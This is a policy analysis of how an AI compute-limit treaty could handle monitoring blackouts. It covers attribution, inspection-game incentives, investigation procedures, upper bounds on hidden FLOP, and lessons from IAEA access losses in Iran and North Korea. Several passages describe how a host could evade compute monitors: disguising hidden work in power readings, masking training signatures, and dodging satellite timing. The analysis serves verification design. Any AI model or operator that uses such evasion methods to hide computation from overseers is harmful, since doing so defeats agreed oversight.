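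Attacks by third parties weaken the evidence against a cheating host. If a rival's sabotage raised the honest outage rate from 2 to 5 per cent a year, the 57 per cent would fall to about 35. Baliga and colleagues found more generally that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspect, face less retaliation, and become more aggressive too.

### The attribution problem

Attribution means working out who or what caused an event. An AI agreement needs it because the verifier can't treat all equipment faults the same way. If the verifier accepts every fault as an accident, a cheat can break the equipment whenever it wants to hide something. But if the verifier treats every fault as a breach, honest hosts will soon be found in violation because of ordinary hardware failures, and they will leave the agreement.

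Treating every outage as a breach would soon lead to false accusations. If 100 honest sites each had a 2 per cent chance of an outage in a year, the verifier would wrongly declare about two breaches a year. Even at 0.2 per cent, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful finding within five years. Governments have come close to acting on such errors. Baliga and colleagues recount that in 1998 the US Defense Department traced an intrusion into its networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

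Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors a defender can make: seeing an attack that never happened, missing one that did, and blaming the wrong attacker. In their model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does replacing a wrong accusation with no accusation. But detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify can weaken deterrence. Pursuing too much certainty can also weaken it, because a defender that sometimes gets conclusive proof may stop acting on evidence it used to consider sufficient. A verifier should therefore be able to say that it does not know who caused a blackout, without letting hosts assume that sabotage will go unpunished unless there is conclusive proof.

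### Committing to investigate

Inspection games are a branch of game theory that began with Cold War arms control. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, obeys the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the problem as a statistical test in which one side may manipulate the data. It also shows the value of "leadership", in which the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it.

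A small example shows how leadership works. A host gains 1 unit from a secret computing run hidden by a blackout and loses 9 if an investigation exposes it. The verifier investigates a fraction q of blackouts, and each investigation exposes any secret run. A cheat can then expect to gain:

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once q, the share of blackouts the verifier investigates, exceeds 10 per cent. But the verifier loses 1 unit by investigating and 20 if a secret run goes undiscovered, so without a commitment to investigate, it will do so only when it thinks the chance of cheating is above 5 per cent. In equilibrium, 5 per cent of blackouts hide a secret run and the verifier investigates 10 per cent of all blackouts.

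If the verifier instead commits in advance to investigating slightly more than 10 per cent, chosen at random, the host does better by obeying. The verifier spends about the same, and the host makes no secret runs. If investigations exposed only half the cheats, the verifier would have to investigate 20 per cent. The commitment has to be binding, because a verifier whose hosts all behave will be tempted to save money by not investigating.

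Limiting the number of inspections creates a separate weakness. In a game devised by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer period, and the inspectee can count them. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), if the inspector can commit to its strategy, the inspectee obeys the rules while visits remain but has no reason to after the last one. An AI agreement that allowed three special inspections a year would be weakest after the third, so investigations of blackouts should not count towards such a limit.

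Committing to investigate is different from committing to punish. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender gains by fixing its responses in advance, but that after especially ambiguous attacks, the best policy may be to retaliate less than it otherwise would.

### Should refusal count as proof?

Baker and colleagues cite the nuclear practice of treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and some economic theory supports this practice. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but may keep quiet. Buyers assume that silent sellers are hiding something, so the seller with the best goods provides proof. The remaining silent sellers then look worse on average, so the next best provides proof too, and this continues until only the worst seller is left, with nothing to gain from proof. By the same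 logic, hosts with clean records will show them, and the verifier can assume the worst about the rest.

The argument depends on the seller having proof to show. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that if some sellers have nothing to disclose, sellers who are withholding evidence can hide among them. Iran's claim that sabotage had destroyed the Karaj recordings put it in a position to do the same, since nobody could show that it still had them. The technical part of the remedy is to require a host to keep a second copy of its records in another building, so that it cannot easily blame one fire for losing everything.

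An operator must also be able to prove that a failure was accidental without giving up too much. That may be hard for an AI company, because inspectors who examine a server hall may see model weights, customer data or military work. The Russian stations show the danger of assuming the worst in such cases. If Russia did silence them, it was probably hiding something, but nobody believes it was hiding a nuclear test, which the network exists to detect.

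Refusal can also be a bargaining tactic or a matter of pride. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors for years in the 1990s, and many governments concluded from this that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had concealed a good deal, but American search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, and the mistaken inference had grave consequences.

For AI, the most serious objection to presuming the host guilty is that it gives rivals a reason to cause blackouts. A state that wanted to see inside another's data centre could sabotage the monitors and then demand access, and the host would have to grant it or accept guilt.

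Bayes' rule shows when the presumption is reasonable. Suppose that, after an outage, there is a 57 per cent chance that the host is cheating, and that 90 per cent of cheats would refuse inspectors. If 30 per cent of honest hosts would also refuse, because of secrets or politics, a refusal raises the chance to 80 per cent. If only 3 per cent of honest hosts would refuse, the chance rises to 98 per cent. For refusal to be strong evidence, the agreement first has to make it easy for honest hosts to accept, for example by using inspectors from neutral countries, or tests that run inside the host's building and report only a pass or fail.

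Even then, the host should be able to rebut the presumption. The presumption should also be kept separate from the simpler procedural charge that the host broke its duty to admit inspectors, which can be proved without knowing what happened inside the building.

### An investigation that ends in a finding

At Karaj the two sides spent almost six months arguing over access, evidence and the safety of the cameras because they had not agreed on them beforehand. An AI agreement could settle most of these issues in advance, for example with the timetable below.

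Within a day of a blackout, the host reports what it knows, and nobody moves the failed equipment. Both sides seal the storage media, as Iran and the IAEA agreed to do for the agency's equipment in September 2021. Within three days, a joint team with some members from neither side visits the site, photographs everything in place and collects the devices. If the host's police are investigating a crime, they work alongside the team and cannot use their investigation to keep it out.

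The team then has a week to report which devices failed, in what order and how. Both sides will already hold spare devices from the same batch, which they can take apart to test claims that the equipment was faulty or used by an attacker. Iran, by contrast, was not due to get a sample camera until 19 December, 179 days after the attack. According to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*, Grossi said other countries routinely check cameras before installation, so it would have been easy to provide one earlier.

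If the cause is still unclear, the investigation escalates. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, beginning with requests for clarification through a standing commission of experts. The verifier can then sample more of the suspect site's records and interview more of its staff. With the host's cooperation, it can use more intrusive methods, such as tests that reveal more than a pass or fail, or direct inspection of the host's code. In an extreme case, it can demand that some or all of the host's clusters stay off until the investigation ends. That stops any continuing violation at those clusters but is a heavy burden on the host, so an agreement would need to strictly limit how long the shutdown could last.

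A panel issues its finding on day 30, whether or not the host has cooperated. *IAEA Safeguards Reaching Safeguards Conclusions*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that the IAEA's way of reaching conclusions must be impartial and technically sound if governments are to keep trusting it. The same applies to the panel, which is a reason to give its neutral members the deciding votes.

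The panel would decide separately what stopped the data and whether the host did its duty. It could attribute the stoppage to a fault, the host or a third party, or find that the cause cannot be determined. The host's duty would be to report the blackout, preserve the evidence and admit the team. At Karaj, a panel might have blamed a third party for the two damaged cameras and Iran for removing the two intact ones, and left undetermined what happened to the missing recorder. It would almost certainly have found that Iran had failed in its duty.

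The agreement also has to set a standard of proof. If a panel started from 5 per cent suspicion and required 95 per cent certainty before blaming the host, it would need evidence 361 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest host. An outage alone is 25 times as likely from a cheat in the first example above and 250 times as likely in the second, so neither would be enough without further evidence, such as missing recordings. A lower standard would be reasonable for a finding that led only to closer monitoring.

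Some findings will be "undetermined", and a host that cheats will try to get that result. The panel can counter this by keeping a record of unexplained outages. An honest site with a 2 per cent chance of an outage each year would have outages in two or more years out of five only about once in 260 cases. The panel may reasonably give a host the benefit of the doubt after the first unexplained outage, but after the second it should start from a much higher suspicion of sabotage than 5 per cent.

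## How much computing could have been hidden during the gap

Whatever a panel decides about the cause of a blackout, other governments will want to know how much forbidden work the host could have done during it. The verifier can calculate an upper limit from the number and type of chips that went unmonitored, though nobody can measure the actual amount afterwards.

### The upper bound

The hidden computing cannot exceed:

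N × s × u × T

Here N is the number of unmonitored chips, s is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve), and T is the length of the gap in seconds.

Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. With 50 per cent utilisation and a gap of 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the ceiling is:

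100,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The site would reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.3 days and 10^26 in 23 days. If only a fifth of the chips were unmonitored, reaching 10^26 would take 116 days.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Baker and colleagues put it between below 1 per cent and around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the engineering, with about 50 per cent common in training. Assuming 50 per cent therefore gives a realistic estimate rather than an upper limit. At 90 per cent, the same gap could hide 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

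The host might also have brought in extra chips while the cameras were off, which would make N larger than the last inventory count. The site's electricity supply limits how many chips it could run. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, or 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. A site with a 160-megawatt connection and no generators of its own could therefore run at most about 100,000 H100s.

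T starts at the last trustworthy reading, as the nuclear deadlines do. Separate gaps add up, because engineers can save a partly trained model to disk and resume training later. Ten three-day gaps could hide as much computing as one thirty-day gap, so the verifier needs a running total for each host across all its sites.

### Newer chips and the thresholds in law

Nvidia's Rubin chips are much faster than the H100. For a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of them, Nvidia lists 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers and 7 × 10^20 in 8-bit numbers, or 4 × 10^15 and 17.5 × 10^15 per chip. 8-bit numbers are less precise, but a chip can multiply more of them each second, so the verifier should probably assume the 8-bit format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,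 already uses 8-bit numbers to estimate what training runs cost.

Sites have also grown. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, the largest one in September 2024 had 100,000 H100s, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, an American site, would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. Even so, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second.

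The table applies the formula at 50 per cent utilisation.

| Unmonitored chips | Ceiling for 30 days | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 2.6 × 10^25 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 Rubin chips, 16-bit | 5.2 × 10^26 | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| 100,000 Rubin chips, 8-bit | 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.2 hours | 32 hours |
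| The equivalent of 1.4 million H100s | 1.8 × 10^27 | 4 hours | 40 hours |

The European Union's AI Act uses the lower of these two thresholds. California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26, as did a US executive order that temporarily required developers to report large training runs, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). These laws impose extra duties on developers who exceed the thresholds, but none of them forbids a larger run.

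The draft treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the computing used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and would require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. The site with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^22 threshold in 200 seconds and the 10^24 limit in under six hours.

### Evidence that survives the gap

The formula assumes that every chip worked on something forbidden for the whole gap. Records kept outside the site can often show that this was impossible.

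Electricity records are the most useful, because the grid company has its own meters. At 1 kilowatt per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, H100s need about 56 gigawatt-hours to do 10^26 FLOP, not counting cooling. If the site used only 10 gigawatt-hours during the gap, its H100s cannot have done 10^26 FLOP at that efficiency. Rubin chips using 8-bit numbers would need only about 8 gigawatt-hours, so the verifier has to know which chips were inside.

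A host state may be able to falsify one meter, but the false reading would leave a mismatch upstream, because the power leaving a substation equals the power its customers use, apart from small losses. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, the public utility in British Columbia, made this comparison with readings from about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. The growers had been taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and the utility cut theft by more than 80 per cent. The method fails if the site generates its own power, a case Parshall leaves aside.

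The same records could help find chips that the host moved elsewhere during the blackout. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American homes. Parshall finds that such a group on its own meter would be easy to spot. If it shared a meter with a much larger business, inspectors would have to visit likely buildings. In many of Parshall's scenarios for the United States, that would take roughly as many visits as the country's workplace-safety inspectors now make, about 30,000 a year.

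Cooling leaves a record too, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Baker and colleagues cite 1,800 to 2,900 litres of water per megawatt-hour for evaporative cooling. At that rate, a 100-megawatt load would use between four and seven million litres a day, which the water company would notice. Data centres that cool with electric chillers use hardly any water, so this evidence exists only at some sites.

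Infrared satellites can photograph a data centre's heat without any equipment in the host country. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection of data centres reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly because of the cooling equipment. Each image captures only a moment, though. If a host ran its chips for a random quarter of the gap, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that ten clear images, taken at times it could not predict, would all show an idle site. But a host that knows the satellites' timetable can pause the chips whenever one passes over.

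Traffic records help the verifier confirm legitimate work, although they do not directly limit hidden computing, because a training run needs no outside connection once the data is in the building. If the taps at the outer boundary kept working, the verifier can rerun a sample of the answers the site sent to its customers and estimate how much chip time they took. Baker and colleagues warn that a host could inflate this estimate, for example by declaring the same job twice or padding its code with calculations the chips never performed.

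These records work best together. Suppose the substation's meters show that the site with 100,000 H100s had no power for the first 8 days of the 30. The ceiling falls from 1.3 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors then find that the fire that caused the blackout destroyed 10,000 chips, which lowers the ceiling to 8.6 × 10^25. If the verifier can also confirm that customers used 60 per cent of the remaining chip time, the ceiling falls to 3.4 × 10^25. The host could then show that it had stayed within a limit of 10^26, but not within a limit of 10^25.

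### Compute accounting from power readings

For chips that ran throughout the gap, the verifier needs compute accounting. The main error in this accounting comes from the difference between activity and useful work. A chip may use an hour of machine time while waiting for data. In training, chips also often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory.

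One method Baker and colleagues describe is to audit the hours during which the chips were active. Over 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. If the host's confirmed jobs came to 10^26 FLOP, they would have taken 55.6 million chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation, leaving 16.4 million unexplained.

That remainder depends on the assumed utilisation. If the host's engineers had secretly reached 60 per cent, the jobs would have taken only 46.3 million chip-hours. That would have left the host 9.3 million more to spare than the verifier thought, enough for another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the engineers had managed only 40 per cent, the jobs would have taken 69.4 million chip-hours, and an honest host would seem to have nearly 14 million more to spare than it really had. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but achievable utilisation and offering hosts technical help to reach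 it.

Another method estimates the number of operations from the energy the chips used. Kimpson and colleagues tested how well this works against a host that is trying to cheat. They had difficulty because the energy per operation varies widely. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, it ranged from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for the most demanding 32-bit ones. Even among 16-bit operations, it varied by a factor of two. A host can therefore run its declared job on numbers that take little energy and use the energy saved to run a hidden job. The meter will read the same as if the host had run only the declared job, on numbers that take more energy.

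Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden computing as a share of what the chip could have done at full speed in the declared number format. With a power meter and a confirmed 16-bit format, they could not rule out hidden work equal to up to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden job may use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast. This is a worst case that may be unreachable in practice, but they did carry out an attack that hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

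If that result carried over to the 100,000 H100s, which could do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at full speed, the attack would hide about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the ceiling for a month with no monitoring, so a power meter that survives a blackout is of little use by itself unless its readings are low. The estimate is rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips of one type, not a whole data centre.

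If the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own chips and knows the host's clock speed, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.34. Without the clock speed it stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for observing the clock that is deployable today. With further assumptions about what the hidden job is and how much power an idling chip draws, they reduce the figure to 0.059. At the example site that is still about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

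Power readings may be better evidence of what kind of work a site did than of how much. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site that replaces its declared inference with training. Training repeats the same steps, which gives its power draw a regular pulse that inference lacks. A host could hide the pulse by smoothing out the frequencies around it, so this evidence can also be manipulated.

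### Why uranium is easier

After a gap at the storeroom with 100 cans, inspectors can measure the uranium that is left, and nobody can have taken more than the 500 kilograms of uranium-235 that was there. Compute is used as the chips produce it, so the amount that could have been hidden grows with every day of the gap.

An enrichment plant is a closer comparison, since its output during a gap also depends on the number of machines, their speed and how long they run. But enriched uranium is made from less enriched uranium, so inspectors can later compare what went in with what came out. A hidden training run uses electricity and data, but it does not use up the data.

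The product of hidden computing can also be easy to hide, because a set of model weights is a file that may be small enough to fit on one disk. An inspector who finds a copy cannot know how many others exist, and finding none is only weak evidence that there are none. New evidence can lower the upper estimate of hidden computing, but rarely to zero.

Better algorithms let the same amount of computing achieve more. The draft treaty cites research showing that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability have fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now, and the site with 100,000 H100s would need less than 8 days instead of 23. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the draft treaty, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed sevenfold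 by itself. Because of such gains, the treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well as training. Parshall assumes that algorithms would improve by about 50 per cent a year under such a treaty, which would shorten the 23 days to about 15.

Hidden work can also lose value over time. Using growth rates for such a treaty, Parshall calculates that a secret training run is worth continuing for only about two years before a run started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. A gap from five years ago is therefore less worrying than one from last month, although a model that was dangerous when the host trained it will stay dangerous.

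### Breakout time

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, the simplest equivalent is the time a host would need to exceed a compute limit, as in the table above. A state with no suitable site would have to build one first. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In a monitoring blackout at an existing site, the host does not need that construction time.

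Passing a limit does not by itself give a state an advantage that its rivals would fear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) therefore estimates how long a secret programme would need to catch up with a rival that is honestly observing a pause, which is closer to nuclear breakout time. In the model, one country is six months behind another, and both stop advancing their AI but keep adding chips. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries would have far more chips, even though neither's AI had improved. If the two countries had equal compute from the start, catching up would take 4.4 months.

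Gan then asks when the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring. A shorter catch-up time means the verifier has to find a secret programme sooner, which costs more. In the main example, the cost exceeds the benefit once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause. A one-month delay in responding would bring that date forward to month 15, and a two-month delay to month 11.

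A blackout should have much the same effect as a delay, since the verifier can't find anything until the blackout ends. If so, Gan's figures imply that the agreement could survive a total blackout of about five months at the start of the pause. After a year it could survive about seven weeks, and after 18 months only about six days.

These figures show a trend and should not be used to set a deadline. Gan chose the governments' costs and benefits for illustration, and took the speed of AI progress from a scenario. The model also assumes that overtaking the rival is decisive. In one of Gan's calculations, the country that was behind overtakes its paused rival, but the rival restarts on schedule and still builds the most advanced AI first. If only building the most advanced AI first mattered, even a successful breakout would achieve little.

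The opposite risk is that AI systems learn to do AI research themselves. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list how long states would need to reach a given level of AI as an open research question, and raise the possibility that automated research could make that time very short even for a state with little compute. A limit on FLOP would then give the verifier much less warning than either calculation suggests.

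### Violations that need little computing

An agreement might also ban the use of a particular model, and using a model takes far less computing than training one. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token the model produces. For a model with a trillion weights, 1,000 H100s (1 per cent of the chips at the example site) at 10 per cent utilisation would produce about 50,000 tokens a second, or 4.3 billion a day. A day's output would take less than 10^22 FLOP, below even the draft treaty's monitoring threshold for training.

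The upper bound is useless for such a violation. Almost any gap leaves enough room to hide it, and errors in compute accounting would too, even if every monitor were working. The draft treaty is therefore meant to stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model, and it says that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. On the related problem of secret sites, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. After a blackout at a site that might hold a banned model, the verifier would have to focus on whether the weights were ever in the building and whether they could have left it.

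### The longest tolerable blackout

The formula can also run in reverse. If M is the most hidden computing that the parties are willing to leave unexplained, the longest tolerable gap is:

T = M ÷ (N × s × u)

M should be well below the agreement's limit, because a host could use a blackout to continue training an existing model. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the host has lawfully trained a model with 9 × 10^25. Training it further would pass the limit after another 10^25 FLOP. The site with 100,000 H100s would need 2.3 days for that extra training, instead of 23 days for a complete run. With Rubin chips and 16-bit numbers, it would need 14 hours.

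Detection delay also counts against this allowance. After a two-day delay, the H100 site would be about seven hours from the limit, and the Rubin site would already have passed it.

Monitoring each hall separately would lengthen these times, which better sensors cannot do. If a site has five halls, and the monitors in each have their own power supply and data line, a single fault will hide only a fifth of the chips. The tolerable gap would then be five times as long, or almost 12 days for the H100 site and almost 3 for the Rubin site. This layout protects mainly against accidents and small-scale tampering.

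The number of days for each site will also change, since a host can make its site several times faster by replacing the chips. It would therefore be better to set M in the text and recalculate the days whenever the host declares new equipment. The parties would also have to lower M regularly as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement cited in the draft treaty, an M of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^24 after two to give the same protection.

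## When inspectors lose access

The longest tolerable gap is days or weeks, and the formula for it assumes that the gap will end. Inspectors have been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium since 13 June 2025, almost eighteen months ago. A gap of that length at the example site with 100,000 H100s would allow about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP of unmonitored computation, more than 200 times the EU threshold. No allowance that governments could accept would cover that much, so the verifier's main problem becomes regaining access.

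### Iran before the strikes

Iran withdrew access in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring that came with the 2015 nuclear deal. It kept the camera recordings and said it would delete them if American sanctions were still in place after three months. The IAEA never received them. Other monitoring also ended in February 2021, including access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, according to a table the IAEA published in September 2025. Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants.

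In September 2021 Iran agreed to let technicians service the monitoring equipment and change its storage media. Western governments then dropped a planned rebuke at the IAEA's board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The arrangement broke down at Karaj but kept most of the cameras running, though nobody outside Iran could see the pictures.

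In June 2022, the same week the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) criticised Iran over unexplained uranium traces, Iran removed 27 cameras and the instruments that continuously measured enrichment levels. About 40 cameras stayed because they were part of Iran's basic safeguards agreement, not the 2015 deal. Iran let the IAEA put a few cameras back in 2023 but kept their recordings, as it had kept earlier ones. Later that year it barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for Iran. It could do this without closing any site because safeguards agreements let a state reject individual inspectors.

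The early losses mattered more once the later ones followed. Inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and at one of the Natanz plants on 11 June. They knew how much uranium Iran had and that its declared plants contained more than 20,000 centrifuges, but not how many other centrifuges Iran had made since 2021. An AI verifier would be in the same position if it monitored every declared data centre but had lost track of the chip supply. If it then lost its monitoring at the data centres too, it could not say how many chips the host might have elsewhere.

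### From the strikes to November 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to explain activities at undeclared sites. That day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to a visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on the 13th, and the agency cancelled the visit.

Iran was only partly responsible for the first weeks of the blackout. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a September report to its board, says the agency stopped inspections for safety reasons with Iran's agreement and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June. But Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had written on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare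 any transfer of nuclear material. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided otherwise.

In August Iran proposed that the agency would have to request each visit to an undamaged site separately. For damaged sites, Iran would send a report within a month of a deal, and the two sides would negotiate access only after that. Grossi refused to treat the existing obligations as suspended. The compromise, which he and Araghchi signed in Cairo on 9 September, kept ordinary notice for undamaged sites and committed Iran to report on the damaged ones "at the earliest possible time", but set no date.

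The agency tested the agreement at once, giving notice on 10 and 11 September of inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan. Iran at first admitted inspectors only to a research reactor in Tehran, according to the November 2025 edition of the IAEA's report. Access then improved, and by 11 November Iran counted 11 inspections since late August, but it never delivered the report on the damaged sites. On 20 November the board passed another resolution, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. The resolution was not the only cause, because Iranian officials had already called the agreement void, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

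By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had visited none of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA's February 2026 edition. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and inspections stopped. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. Between those visits, Grossi said that a memorandum between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

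At the last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November the agency asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

Iran tended to give access when the IAEA board threatened a resolution and to retaliate after the board passed one. The threat of board action preceded the servicing deal of September 2021 and the Karaj settlement that December. Iran removed the cameras around the vote of June 2022 and ended the Cairo agreement after the vote of November 2025. After a vote in November 2024, it announced it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 per cent uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a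 Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* These are only five cases, and the board tended to vote when talks were already going badly, so the votes may not have caused all of what followed.

### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed on site to verify the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and oil deliveries stopped. On 12 December North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. It then cut the seals and disabled the cameras itself, and the inspectors left on 31 December.

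On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said one more day was enough because it had used up the rest in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal. About 8,000 spent fuel rods had been under IAEA seals. They contained about 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, more than three significant quantities, and North Korea said that year that it had extracted the plutonium. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

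IAEA inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement to shut down Yongbyon. In April 2009, a day after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea ended its cooperation with the agency. The inspectors removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left on 16 April. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test 39 days later, and the inspectors have not returned.

The monitoring equipment worked both times. Nobody had to work out who had disabled it or why, and other governments knew within days that North Korea could use the plutonium, but they could not agree on a response that would stop it. An AI verifier would have even less time. The example site could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the 19 days between North Korea's first request and the inspectors' departure in 2002.

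### The arguments over access to Iran

Iran argues first that inspections cannot be carried out under threat of attack. In February 2026 it wrote that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it cited the American president's public threats against its nuclear sites. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, also said that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

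The IAEA says that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, or make cooperation depend on the removal of perceived threats. The agency has been flexible about methods, for example offering in February to examine the new Isfahan plant's design documents in Tehran instead of at the plant. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out.

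Danger alone does not explain Iran's refusal. Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, one of which may have damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, yet it admitted inspectors there in June. IAEA staff have also worked at Zaporizhzhia, on the front line of another war, since September 2022. But Bushehr's location is public and its fuel is of little use for a bomb, so a visit there gives an attacker no new information. A report on where Iran keeps 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could give an attacker a target. That is a serious reason for secrecy, although a state secretly building a bomb would give the same reason.

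The attacks led to the closure of the bombed sites, as Iran claims, but not to the non-compliance finding. The board adopted that finding, which concerned much older events, the day before the first attack. Iran's foreign ministry nevertheless attributes the finding to the attacks in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

Iran also wants the agency to condemn the attacks. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency cannot demand inspections until it does so, and that the closure is a wartime security measure rather than an attempt at secrecy (Rahman 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). Grossi came close to condemning them on the first day of the bombing, when he said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and recalled resolutions that call such attacks a violation of the UN Charter. He also told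 the board that Israel had launched the operation, but the agency did not formally condemn it.

Iran's last argument is that others may misuse its information. In November it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential. It had also barred two inspectors who, in May 2025, mistakenly took pages describing the inside of the Fordow plant to Vienna. The agency returned the pages within two weeks, said they held nothing that compromised the plant's security, and called the ban unjustified.

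Iraq is a worse precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors' monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and kept them out until November 2002. So a host can have good reason to fear monitoring equipment even when the verifier is acting in good faith, because one of the verifier's members may not be.

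### The legal tools and what they achieved

| Tool | When it applies | Where the IAEA used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special report | An incident may have caused a loss of material, or left it open to removal | Iran, requested since August 2025 | Iran has sent none |
| Special inspection | The agency considers a state's information inadequate | Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993 | Romania had invited it; North Korea refused |
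| Decision that action is "essential and urgent" | The board wants a state to act without waiting for a dispute to end | North Korea in 1993, Iran | Neither state complied fully |
| Finding that the agency cannot verify non-diversion | The board reviews what the agency has been able to check | North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2025 | Reports to the Security Council |

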